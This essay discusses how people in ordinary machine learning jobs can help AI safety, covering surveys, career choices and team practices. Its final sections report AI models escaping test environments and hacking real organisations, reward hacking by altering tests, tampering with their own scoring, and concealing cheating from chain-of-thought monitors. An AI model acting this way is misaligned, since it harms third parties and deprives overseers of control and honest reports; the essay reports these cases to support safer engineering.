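# How people in mainstream machine learning can contribute to AI safety without becoming safety researchers

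## Who this concerns and why people outside safety teams matter

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with systems that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI) is built with it. Mainstream machine learning means research and engineering on AI systems outside teams whose stated job is safety. It includes professors who study image recognition, engineers who keep training clusters running and doctoral students who tune translation models. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that act against their developers' intentions. Some AI safety researchers work in universities and non-profit institutes, and others work on dedicated teams at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic,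 Google DeepMind and Meta.

Most people in machine learning will never join a safety team, but they still make many decisions that affect safety. They choose which data go into a model and which tests it has to pass, and they decide whether to report anything odd to someone who can act on it. A safety team that examines the finished model has to work with the results of all those decisions.

### The harms that safety work tries to prevent

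People may use AI to build weapons or break into computer systems. A government or company may use it to gain control over others that nobody can check. Large amounts of false or manipulative material may leave the public unable to agree on basic facts. A capable system may also pursue something its developers never intended, and they may not notice or be able to stop it.

Specialists disagree about which of these risks deserves the most worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). A machine learning engineer therefore doesn't have to accept any particular theory of catastrophe for safety work to be relevant. Someone who thinks talk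 of runaway machines is overblown may still care a lot about whether a model helps criminals break into a hospital's network.

### How many people work on each side

The best available count of AI safety workers, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its compiler listed the organisations in the field and estimated each one's headcount from its website. The same compiler estimated about 300 and 100 respectively for 2022.

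These figures are rough. The compiler entered one organisation twice and missed some Chinese groups. A researcher at one Berkeley centre put its technical staff at about 18 full-time equivalents, against the 10 on the list. Some policy institutes spend only part of their effort on safety, so the list overcounts their safety staff. The largest gap is probably in universities, where people do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation. The total has probably grown since the list was compiled. Organisers of AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish their programmes in 2026, though many will not go on to a job in the field.

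Nobody keeps a register of machine learning researchers either. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) built one for the survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, using papers posted to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024 in four subject categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. They found 165,226 different authors. That number includes scientists from other fields who applied AI tools and social scientists who study AI, but it leaves out engineers who don't publish, who may well be the majority in industry. The organisers of a survey at the end of 2024 used a much narrower definition and collected 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023.

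The narrow count is about 33 times the number of technical safety workers (600), and the broad count is about 275 times. These aren't proper ratios, because the counts include everyone who was an author over a period of years, while the 600 is the number of full-time jobs at one moment. But no plausible correction would make the two groups close in size.

### How the two groups came apart

Most of the people who first worried about very capable AI were not building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, worked largely on mathematical theory. The Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which came from the Oxford institute, reported that some people were concerned about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), while others ignored the matter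 "or considered [it] science fiction".

Prominent AI researchers were often in the second camp. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 on an argument between the writer Sam Harris and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni said current systems were so limited that it made no sense to worry at length about superintelligence. He said the people who did worry were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea was "very much a fringe argument".

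He was making a technical claim and a claim about credentials. The technical claim was that the systems of the day were too weak to be dangerous in the way Harris feared, and too unlike any future dangerous system to teach much about it. A blog post of the same year, *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, quoted the exchange and blamed both sides for the gap. It argued that the philosophers' case was abstract and its mathematics hand-waving, and that machine learning researchers, who see themselves as scientists, were likely to scoff at philosophers who called their science dangerous. The post proposed safety research on concrete problems that people could test on existing systems. Its first example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by six machine learning researchers.

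Research of that kind did grow, but mostly in separate institutions. More than fifty of the seventy technical organisations in the 2025 count were founded in 2021 or later. A young researcher who became interested in safety could join one of them, but that usually meant leaving an ordinary research group or product team. The two groups had first separated over a disagreement, and working in different places kept them apart even as opinion in the larger group changed.

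### How opinion among machine learning researchers moved

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 47% of respondents said society should give AI safety research more priority than it did at the time. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked authors from the same conferences a similar question for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 68% wanted more priority for safety.

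The two surveys defined safety research differently, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this may account for the 21-point rise over three years. The 2016 questionnaire defined it narrowly, as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving what AI systems can do, and it excluded any reduction in risk that comes from better capabilities anyway. Its examples included research on long-term existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. After talking to safety researchers, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the definition to cover making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". A researcher who works on making image classifiers reliable could easily see their own subject in that description, and people rarely think their own subject gets too much attention.

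The sample has limits. Of the 3,030 researchers invited, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire, and some had also taken part in 2016. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had somewhat fewer citations. The survey also largely missed people who build products and seldom publish at conferences.

Only 15% of respondents chose the top point on the scale for familiarity with safety, labelled "very familiar (worked on the topic)". If the same share held among the 19,874 authors in the later, narrower count, about 3,000 of them would have done some work on safety broadly understood, several times the number of technical staff at safety organisations. This estimate mixes different years and uses a generous definition, but it is consistent with the complaint that counts of organisations leave out safety work in ordinary research groups. A large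 majority of respondents gave an opinion on safety's priority without having worked on it.

AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, has repeated the 2016 survey, which allows a better comparison over time. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all of the original questions. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. The number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 1,580. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research.

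The figure rose from 47% to 72% in about eight years within one series of surveys. This is stronger evidence of a real shift than the 2019 result, but it has weaknesses. The 2024 round drew on six venues instead of two, and 10% of those invited replied, so people who care about the subject may have been overrepresented. The percentages may also understate the change. Respondents were asked whether safety research should have more priority than it currently does, and the field was far larger in 2024 than in 2016, so someone whose views had stayed the same should have become less likely to ask for more.

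Wanting more safety research is a modest position, compatible with very different views about AI. When asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, according to Portfolio. Their median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, was a substantial or extreme concern for 83% of them, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

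O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts surveys give a distorted picture. They say that asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe wrongly assumes that publishing machine learning papers gives people special insight into the future, and they note that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk. Their own survey, which 4,260 researchers completed in June and July 2024, asked an open question about what one thing most worried respondents about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control (whether systems will follow human values and stay under human direction). Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, ahead of misuse through error or ignorance, misinformation and job losses. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks.

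The two sets of results are compatible. A person can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more, day to day, about something already happening, and a question that allows only one answer records only their first concern. Because the worries were spread over about fifty categories, no topic could get a large share of the answers. But the answers to the open question do rule out the idea that researchers who ask for more safety work are mostly thinking of extinction.

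In a newer poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is probably the same poll, in which case the higher figure presumably includes those who wanted development to stop altogether. The poll carries little weight because, with so few respondents, either figure could easily be off by ten points, and those who chose to answer may not be representative.

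All of these surveys are weakest on the group that matters most, the engineers closest to the most capable models, so what those engineers think is largely guesswork. AI Impacts' researchers believe their 2024 sample probably under-represents staff of frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the sample was drawn from. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

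### Five things such a person can offer

Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. About 31% said that they would resign or threaten to, and 25% that they would speak out in public. People often fall short of their stated intentions, but in 2018 some 3,000 Google employees did sign a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google let the contract lapse. The signatories had influence because the company depended on people like them, whatever their job titles.

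Someone in mainstream machine learning has five kinds of resource to draw on.

- Authority over their own work. An engineer can add a test before release, a researcher can turn down a project, and a reviewer can ask what a paper's method might make easier for an attacker. This is the resource that outsiders find hardest to supply. A safety institute can publish an excellent test, but somebody on the product team has to run it and hold the release if the model fails.
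- Knowledge, especially of how teams really build systems and where they cut corners. It is useful to newcomers choosing what to study and to safety researchers who need to know whether an idea would survive contact with a real training run. It also makes a person credible in conversation with colleagues, a subject on which there are now interview studies and tests of persuasive material. And a hazard that only insiders can see stays hidden unless one of them reports it.
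- Time, which goes into mentoring, reviewing and advice.
- Money. Salaries in the industry are high and many employees own shares, so a donation can pay for someone else's full-time work on safety while the donor stays put.
- Standing, meaning the trust that colleagues, journalists and legislators place in a person because of what they have built or published. A person uses it by signing a statement, as many did between 2023 and 2026, or by speaking under their own name.

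People in mainstream machine learning would probably do much more for safety through decisions they already make in their paid work than by volunteering time, provided those decisions affect systems that many people use. If one in every hundred of the 165,226 authors, or about 1,650 people, gave an hour a week, that would come to about 41 full-time equivalents, adding some 7% to the technical safety workforce of 2025. Those hours would be scattered, and most of the people giving them would lack experience in the subject.

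A researcher's professional standing matters more than people usually recognize. In the dispute of the 2010s, half of Etzioni's argument was that the worried people were not AI scientists. Each established machine learning researcher who voices a considered worry makes that claim harder to repeat, and a philosopher cannot do this, however good their argument.

Few people have much of all five. A doctoral student may have time and some freedom to choose a research topic, but no money and little reputation. A senior engineer at a frontier AI company may have valuable shares and a say over what the company releases, but also a confidentiality agreement that limits what they can tell outsiders. A professor with a secure job can speak freely but may have no first-hand experience of a large training run.

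## Deciding whether to stay in the job and what to offer from it

People in machine learning need to know whether their job does harm before they ask what they can do for safety while in it. An engineer who spends an hour a week on safety tests and forty hours making a dangerous system more powerful may leave the world worse off. How likely that is depends mostly on the employer and the work.

### Which jobs are in dispute

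Capabilities work is work that mainly enables AI systems to do more. At a frontier AI company, it means training larger models, improving their design and making training more efficient. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice non-profit, argues more broadly that most jobs at these companies, including sales, fundraising and operations, speed up progress towards AI powerful enough to transform society. It says scaling (training bigger models on more data with more computing power) contributes most. Adapting finished models and building applications on them probably contribute less, though good products attract investment that pays for further scaling.

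Applied machine learning outside the frontier companies, such as using an existing model to detect card fraud or sort hospital scans, rarely affects what the most capable systems can do. 80,000 Hours recommends companies that do this work as an alternative to the frontier ones. In these jobs, the main concern is whether the product does harm. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* lists research and development for gambling, payday loans and weapons among the jobs that probably do too much harm to justify, even for someone who gives away part of the salary. The list is admittedly guesswork, but an engineer who tunes a betting app to keep people playing can see the effect in the usage figures.

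Most academic papers do not advance frontier AI, and a professor can usually change topic without changing job, so for academics the choice of research matters more than the choice of employer. However, a university group whose training methods the frontier companies adopt is in much the same position as the companies' own engineers. The line between capabilities and safety research is often unclear. For instance, methods that let a model learn from fewer examples would make AI more powerful but might also make it easier to teach a system what people want.

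### The case against frontier companies

Several software engineers have asked one critic of the frontier companies whether to work for them, and the critic always says "No". The critic argues that these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that none of them is on track to learn how to control systems much more intelligent than people. If both claims are true, each advance brings a catastrophe closer, and an engineer who contributes is making one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. Someone much less certain can still accept a weaker version of this argument, since even a modest chance of human extinction is a serious reason not to hurry.

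Many engineers reply that they would do only safety research at these companies. The critic thinks most safety work there either helps the companies keep scaling or gives them an excuse to. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers widely consider this a safety technique, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Tests for dangerous abilities can likewise become targets for engineers who want a more capable product, and research into how a model works internally may suggest ways to make it more efficient. A researcher who makes an important safety discovery may have signed a contract that forbids sharing it.

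Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that visible safety work helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and market its products. Ellen adds that managers can order a safety researcher to do product work, and the researcher must comply or lose the job. Ellen wants career advisers to stop recommending these companies altogether, because a whole community's refusal would warn the public in a way that one person's cannot.

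These arguments show that safety work can serve commercial ends. To show that it usually does more harm than good, critics would need to estimate how much each project sped up AI and how much danger it removed, and nobody has such estimates. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of this research still reduces risk overall, but says experts disagree about which research does. The case against capabilities work is much stronger, because that work offers little safety benefit to offset the acceleration.

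### Whether someone else would do the work anyway

The most common defence of a capabilities job is that somebody else would take it. Replaceability is the share of a person's output that someone else would have produced if they hadn't taken the job. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) imagined a charity worker who saves ten lives a week and whose replacement would have saved nine. Her own effect is one life a week, so her replaceability is 90%. MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harmful work, arguing that an engineer at a petrochemical company does no extra damage to the climate if her replacement would have caused the same emissions, and that the world is better off if she gives most of her salary to good charities.

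An engineer who keeps the salary can't rely on that conclusion, because most of the benefit in MacAskill's argument comes from the donations. He also discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If George refuses, someone more zealous will take the job. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill accepts this for George but replies that many young people have no such commitment against, say, finance or oil. An engineer who believes that frontier AI could kill everyone is far more like George than like a graduate without firm views.

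80,000 Hours initially emphasised replaceability, the idea that someone else would do a job if you didn't, and later apologised for oversimplifying it. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says people had wrongly used the idea to dismiss the harm they might do in a job. An employer who loses its first choice may find nobody suitable at the same salary. Anyone it does find is probably less good, and has left or turned down another job. Replaceability reduces a person's effect by an unknown amount, and someone in a very harmful job would still do a lot of harm if that effect were halved.

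All of this applies more strongly to people with rare skills. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that when many employers want a skill, important jobs that need it often go unfilled, and gives machine learning as an example. 80,000 Hours notes that the frontier companies' high salaries and fast hiring also suggest that a shortage of talent is holding them back. A specialist in large training runs therefore has little reason to assume 90%, though a junior web developer competing with hundreds of similar applicants might have more.

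80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, which collects conflicting views from eleven experts, includes a related defence. One expert noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the field and might learn a great deal that later helps safety. But someone who joins a small team training a frontier model contributes a larger share to that work. And a six-thousandth of a very large harm may still outweigh the good that one person does later.

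### Whether people inside use their influence

Another defence is that worried employees can change what the company does. A commenter replying to Ellen argues that they may be better placed to do this on capabilities teams than on safety teams. Colleagues expect a safety researcher to talk about danger, so they can dismiss those warnings more easily than warnings from an engineer who is building the system. Capabilities staff may also see developments that the safety team does not.

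The critic who answers "No" doubts that a new recruit will get the chance to report a danger or redirect the company. Companies will probably restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff as the stakes rise. Anyone who reports a danger publicly is unlikely to get a second opportunity, which encourages them to wait, perhaps for too long. An employee who wanted to redirect the company would have to reach a senior position without adopting its outlook, then push against its financial interests and survive the reaction.

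The limited evidence of insiders succeeding mostly concerns groups, such as the Google employees whose petition against Project Maven worked. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* claims that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, which prompted "meaningful clarifications and commitments", but it names none of them. Its other two examples from OpenAI are Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded a forecasting organisation, but both built those careers after leaving.

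OpenAI's staff showed similar collective power in 2023, but they used it against the non-profit board that supervised the company. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, employees threatened to leave. Altman returned and the board was replaced. In spring 2024 several senior members of a safety team resigned, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. The company had reportedly not given the team the 20% of its computing power that it had publicly promised.

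Staff clearly have influence when many of them act together, but there is very little public evidence that individual employees change much by quiet persuasion. Outsiders can't rule it out, because such persuasion might leave no public trace even when it works. An employee who has been there for a few years, however, knows whether any decision went differently because of something they said. 80,000 Hours advises people not to make influence over a company's culture a big reason for joining.

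### The conditional answer

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on working at frontier companies as "it's complicated". It favours jobs in safety research, information security and governance, and suggests avoiding most other jobs there unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to want it to succeed. It thinks people do better at these companies if they understand the risks well, resist social pressure and can afford to leave.

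It allows some exceptions for work that speeds up AI. One rests on the idea that computing power will keep growing whatever researchers do, so a delay now could lead to a more sudden and dangerous jump later. Ellen replies that this growth depends partly on AI companies, whose orders encourage chipmakers to produce more. That is at least partly right, and it weakens the exception. The other is that an unusually responsible company might do good by staying ahead of careless ones. This could be true, but employees of every leading company can tell themselves that theirs is the responsible one.

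The guide's last large update was in August 2024, so its comparison of companies is out of date. 80,000 Hours also discloses, in a footnote about someone else's article, that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. That's a good reason to hear from people without such ties as well, though it doesn't refute the advice.

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains one such decision in unusual detail. Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the description of how its models should behave. He believes AI has a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan to prevent this. He joined because he thought he was especially suited to the task, and that safety-minded people can do good even in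 an organisation that does harm overall.

He also arranged in advance to need the company's approval only for public writing about his work there. If he couldn't write as he wishes, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. He intends to live so that he could comfortably lose both his salary and the value of his shares. One commenter thought the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused him of rationalising. That is hard for outsiders to judge, but because he wrote down his reasons, readers can later compare them with what he did. His argument depends on the particular safety work he went to do, so it is of little use to someone who trains larger models.

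This conditional advice is more convincing than a blanket "No" for jobs in safety or security. The critic's "No" is the better starting point for people whose main work is scaling frontier models, and anyone who departs from it should be able to show roughly why.

### A calculation

The disagreement is easier to see as a sum. The yearly effect of staying in a job is:

harm avoided through one's contributions − output × (1 − replaceability) × harm per unit of output

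The part after the minus sign is the counterfactual harm of the work, which is how much more harm happens with this person in the job than would have happened otherwise. If the result of the subtraction is positive, having this person in the job reduces harm overall.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer makes training runs faster at a frontier AI company. She completes 10 projects a year, and the company would have completed 8 of them without her, so her replaceability is 80%. Each project does 4 points of harm, on an arbitrary scale, by making dangerous models arrive sooner. She also persuaded her team to adopt a new release test and close a security hole, which she estimates avoids 12 points of harm a year. Her net benefit is 12 − 10 × 0.2 × 4, or +4 points a year.

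The next step is to change one input at a time across the range she finds plausible.

| Input | Her estimate | Plausible range | Result at the worse end | Result at the better end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (projects) | 10 | 8 to 12 | +2.4 | +5.6 |
| Replaceability | 80% | 50% to 95% | −8 | +10 |
| Harm per project | 4 | 1 to 16 | −20 | +10 |
| Harm avoided | 12 | 0 to 24 | −8 | +16 |

Harm per project affects the result most, and nobody can measure it. But much of her uncertainty about it is uncertainty about how dangerous frontier AI is. If the models are four times as dangerous as she thought, a test that stops a bad release also prevents four times as much harm. Harm avoided rises to 48, counterfactual harm rises to 32, and the result is still positive. To justify staying, she has to prevent at least as much harm as two of her projects cause, because two would not have happened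 without her. So the answer usually depends on how much harm she prevents, which is also the input she can learn most about.

The critic would object that if the main danger is running out of time to learn how to control very capable systems, a release test for this year's model doesn't restore any of that time. The harm avoided then stays near zero however dangerous AI turns out to be, and the answer is negative unless the engineer is fully replaceable. She therefore has to ask whether her contributions reduce the same kind of harm that her projects cause.

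An engineer also can't choose flattering figures for her influence and her replaceability separately, because the two are linked. As 80,000 Hours notes, managers listen more to criticism from people who do excellent work, and a company finds such people hard to replace. An engineer who claims a lot of influence should usually assume she is harder to replace. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a prospective employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. Someone already in the job can find out how long the team's last vacancy stayed open and which projects stopped in the meantime.

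The calculation compares staying in the job with leaving it and doing nothing for safety. If the engineer could prevent 20 points of harm a year in another job, +4 is a poor result. The calculation also omits any benefits of the product and the value of donations from her salary.

Even if the benefits exceed the harms, they may not justify the work morally. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a rough reading of the philosophical literature, that benefits about 100 times the harms can outweigh most objections. For lower ratios, it asks whether the job harms people as a means to an end, and whether they have agreed to the risk or are being exploited. Two to five times may be enough if the harm is only a side effect. The engineer's benefits are only 1.5 times her harms, and the people who bear the risk never agreed to it, so she would fail this test.

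MacAskill's reasoning is more favourable to her. A risk of extinction falls on everyone, much as the harm from carbon emissions does, so if she lowers the total risk, nobody is worse off. But this argument depends on a margin of 4 points built from guesses, and people tend to overestimate benefits when they have a salary and shares to lose. She should want a much wider margin, based on things that have already happened.

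### Choosing what to contribute

Someone who stays in the job still has to choose among many possible contributions. A simple procedure is to treat each one as a guess about what will help, and to test these guesses, starting with those that are easiest to test.

1. List resources in specific terms. Authority, knowledge, time, money and standing are a useful checklist, but "I approve changes to the release process" is a better entry than "I have some influence". Include limits such as confidentiality agreements, a visa that depends on the employer or people who depend on the salary.
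2. Estimate the counterfactual effect of each possible contribution. Ask who would do it otherwise, how likely it is to work and how much would change if it did. Mentoring for a programme that already has more volunteers than students does little good, even if the mentor is excellent.
3. Start with whatever can be tested most cheaply, even if something else looks more valuable on paper. A few hours are often enough to show that an estimate was badly wrong.
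4. Set a review date, usually three to six months away. Write down beforehand which result would justify continuing and which would mean stopping, and show this to someone who doesn't work at the company.

Suppose an engineer works for a firm that sells a medical advice chatbot to clinics. She approves releases, has two free hours a week, can give away £2,000 a year and is unknown outside the firm. She is considering writing a new safety test, mentoring a student and donating money. Nobody else at the firm plans to write the test, so she could make a large difference by writing it, but her manager might refuse to delay a release for it.

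Before proposing anything, she spends four hours reading 50 old conversations and finds three to show the manager in which the chatbot missed signs of an emergency. If she had found none, she could have dropped the idea that day. She decides that if the test isn't part of the release process in four months, she will ask someone more senior or spend the time on mentoring instead. She can make the donation in any case, since it doesn't compete for her time.

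At the review, the employee should count what changed, such as a release that the test delayed or a fault that someone fixed, and leave out hours spent and meetings attended. An engineer at a frontier company would then replace the original estimate of harm avoided in her calculation with the changes she counted.

### When staying has become an excuse

High pay and agreeable colleagues can gradually change what a person believes. 80,000 Hours warns that employees may take risks less seriously because of the people around them. MacAskill discusses a similar danger, that people who take high-paying jobs to donate will lose their ideals and keep the money. Several signs suggest that this is happening.

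- The conditions for leaving keep changing. An engineer said that a broken safety promise would be enough, the company broke one, and she found a reason why it didn't count.
- She can't name a decision in the past year that went differently because of her.
- Her reasons would justify staying at any company, whatever it did. "Someone worse would take my place" is the usual example.
- Everyone she discusses the matter with depends on the company for their income.
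- The right time to leave is always just after the next batch of shares.
- Her work has drifted away from whatever made it worthwhile. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles.

No single sign proves anything, since a person may have sound reasons to wait for shares to vest or to revise a condition. Two or three together are a good reason to redo the calculation with a friend outside the company, who should estimate the harm avoided.

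### When to switch after all

Leaving for a safety job makes most sense when a specific employer has a need the person can meet. Someone who knows machine learning and will accept a government or charity salary can often find a post that would otherwise stay empty, which strengthens the case for moving. It also makes sense to leave when the person's most useful safety work no longer fits into spare hours, or when their current employer forbids it. For someone who scales frontier models, a negative result at two reviews in a row should be enough reason to leave, even without a safety job lined up.

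A general feeling of guilt is a weaker reason to leave, especially for people whose applied or academic work does little harm. Someone who has never tried safety research can spend a few weekends reproducing a published result before giving up a job for it.

Very junior researchers have a better case for staying where they are. *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* reports Andrew Critch's warning against sending people who care about safety into capabilities research. He makes an exception for very junior people who are using general AI research to build skills they will later use for safety. This exception rarely covers research staff at frontier companies, because anyone who can get such a job is probably already good enough to do useful research elsewhere.

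An engineer on a scaling team can also reduce the harm from her work without becoming a safety researcher or resigning publicly. She can transfer to security within the same company, which replaces much of her harmful output with protective work. Or she can take an applied job elsewhere, which removes most of the harm per project and may leave her with enough income to donate and enough time to advise others.

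She should read her contracts before giving notice. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company. Anthropic also once had secret agreements of this kind, though Carlsmith says it has since dropped them. She should also keep enough savings to live on for several months, since government institutes and non-profits generally pay less and a suitable job may take time to find.

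## Changing how one's own team builds and tests models

Someone who stays in an ordinary machine learning job has the most control over what their own team builds. Much of that control comes from setting defaults, such as whether a test machine can reach the internet, how long a password stays valid and whether anyone reads the logs. Engineers outside the safety team set most of these defaults. In 2026 several companies discovered that a wrong setting had let their models break into real organisations during tests.

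### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

AI companies test whether their models can break into computers to learn which safeguards a model needs before release. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find secret information on another machine in a made-up network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes models that reached the real internet during such tests and broke into three organisations' systems.

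According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access. They actually had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environments. The models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious case, one model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

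Meta and OpenAI both used the testing company Irregular and had the same problem. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that OpenAI had disclosed a similar case a day earlier. That case was separate from OpenAI's more serious incident in July, when its models used an unknown software flaw to leave a sealed test environment and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

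In its statement, Meta attributed the error to Irregular and promised a full account later. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. An engineer should take Anthropic's attitude, because the customer could have caught this fault too. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs while they ran, would have helped expose the fault sooner.

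At first Anthropic thought the failures were mainly operational. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had also tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. But it still believes that, even with these flaws in the models, none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been disconnected from the internet, as everyone intended.

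In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. The January incident strengthens this criticism because it went unnoticed for about seven months.

### Training data

Engineers who assemble training data choose the sources, the filters and how much to record about where each item came from. If an older model turns out to have behaved badly, that record helps them find any data it wrote or scored for a newer one. It's tempting to skip because the newer model trains just as well without it. OpenAI has recommended that companies make such data easy to trace, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. OpenAI also wants both AI agents and people to check training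 data for faults, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

A safer default is to require a short file for every dataset before it enters a training run, listing its source, owner, filters and any model that wrote or scored part of it. A team that trains a small model on hospital scans can write this file in a few minutes per dataset, and will need it if a hospital withdraws its permission.

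### Rewards and graders

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If a coding task's grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, a model may get full marks by altering the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. The engineer who writes the task decides what earns points, but often doesn't think of this as a safety decision.

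Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Because Anthropic picked only bad environments, the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few of them do among thousands of good ones. It is still a strong reason to treat a sloppy grader as a safety fault.

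Faulty graders are also common. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A sensible default is for a task's author to show that an honest solution exists, for a colleague to spend half an hour trying to cheat on the task, and for nobody to be allowed to dismiss a warning about their own task.

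A team can also give a grader too much information. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. People and automated monitors check this text to catch bad plans early. OpenAI says it hides the text from the automated graders that determine the reward.

Suppose a grader does see the reasoning and takes off points whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can then raise its score by giving up cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. Training favours both changes, so the model may end up cheating as before without revealing it in its reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning without affecting the reward doesn't create this pressure to hide cheating.

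Both companies have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that graders saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out effects that are difficult to measure. Redwood, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed with the analysis. Anthropic traced its leak to several misconfigurations. An engineer can guard against this by removing the reasoning in the code that all graders share, and by adding an automatic test that stops a run if any reasoning reaches a grader.

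### Isolation of test environments

The person who sets up a test environment decides what it can connect to and what to tell the model about it in the instructions. Anthropic now asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to start with no internet access beyond the connection to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before they run an evaluation.

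Anthropic wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access". When the claim was false, the models could treat real systems as part of the exercise. An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network. Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target often looks for another.

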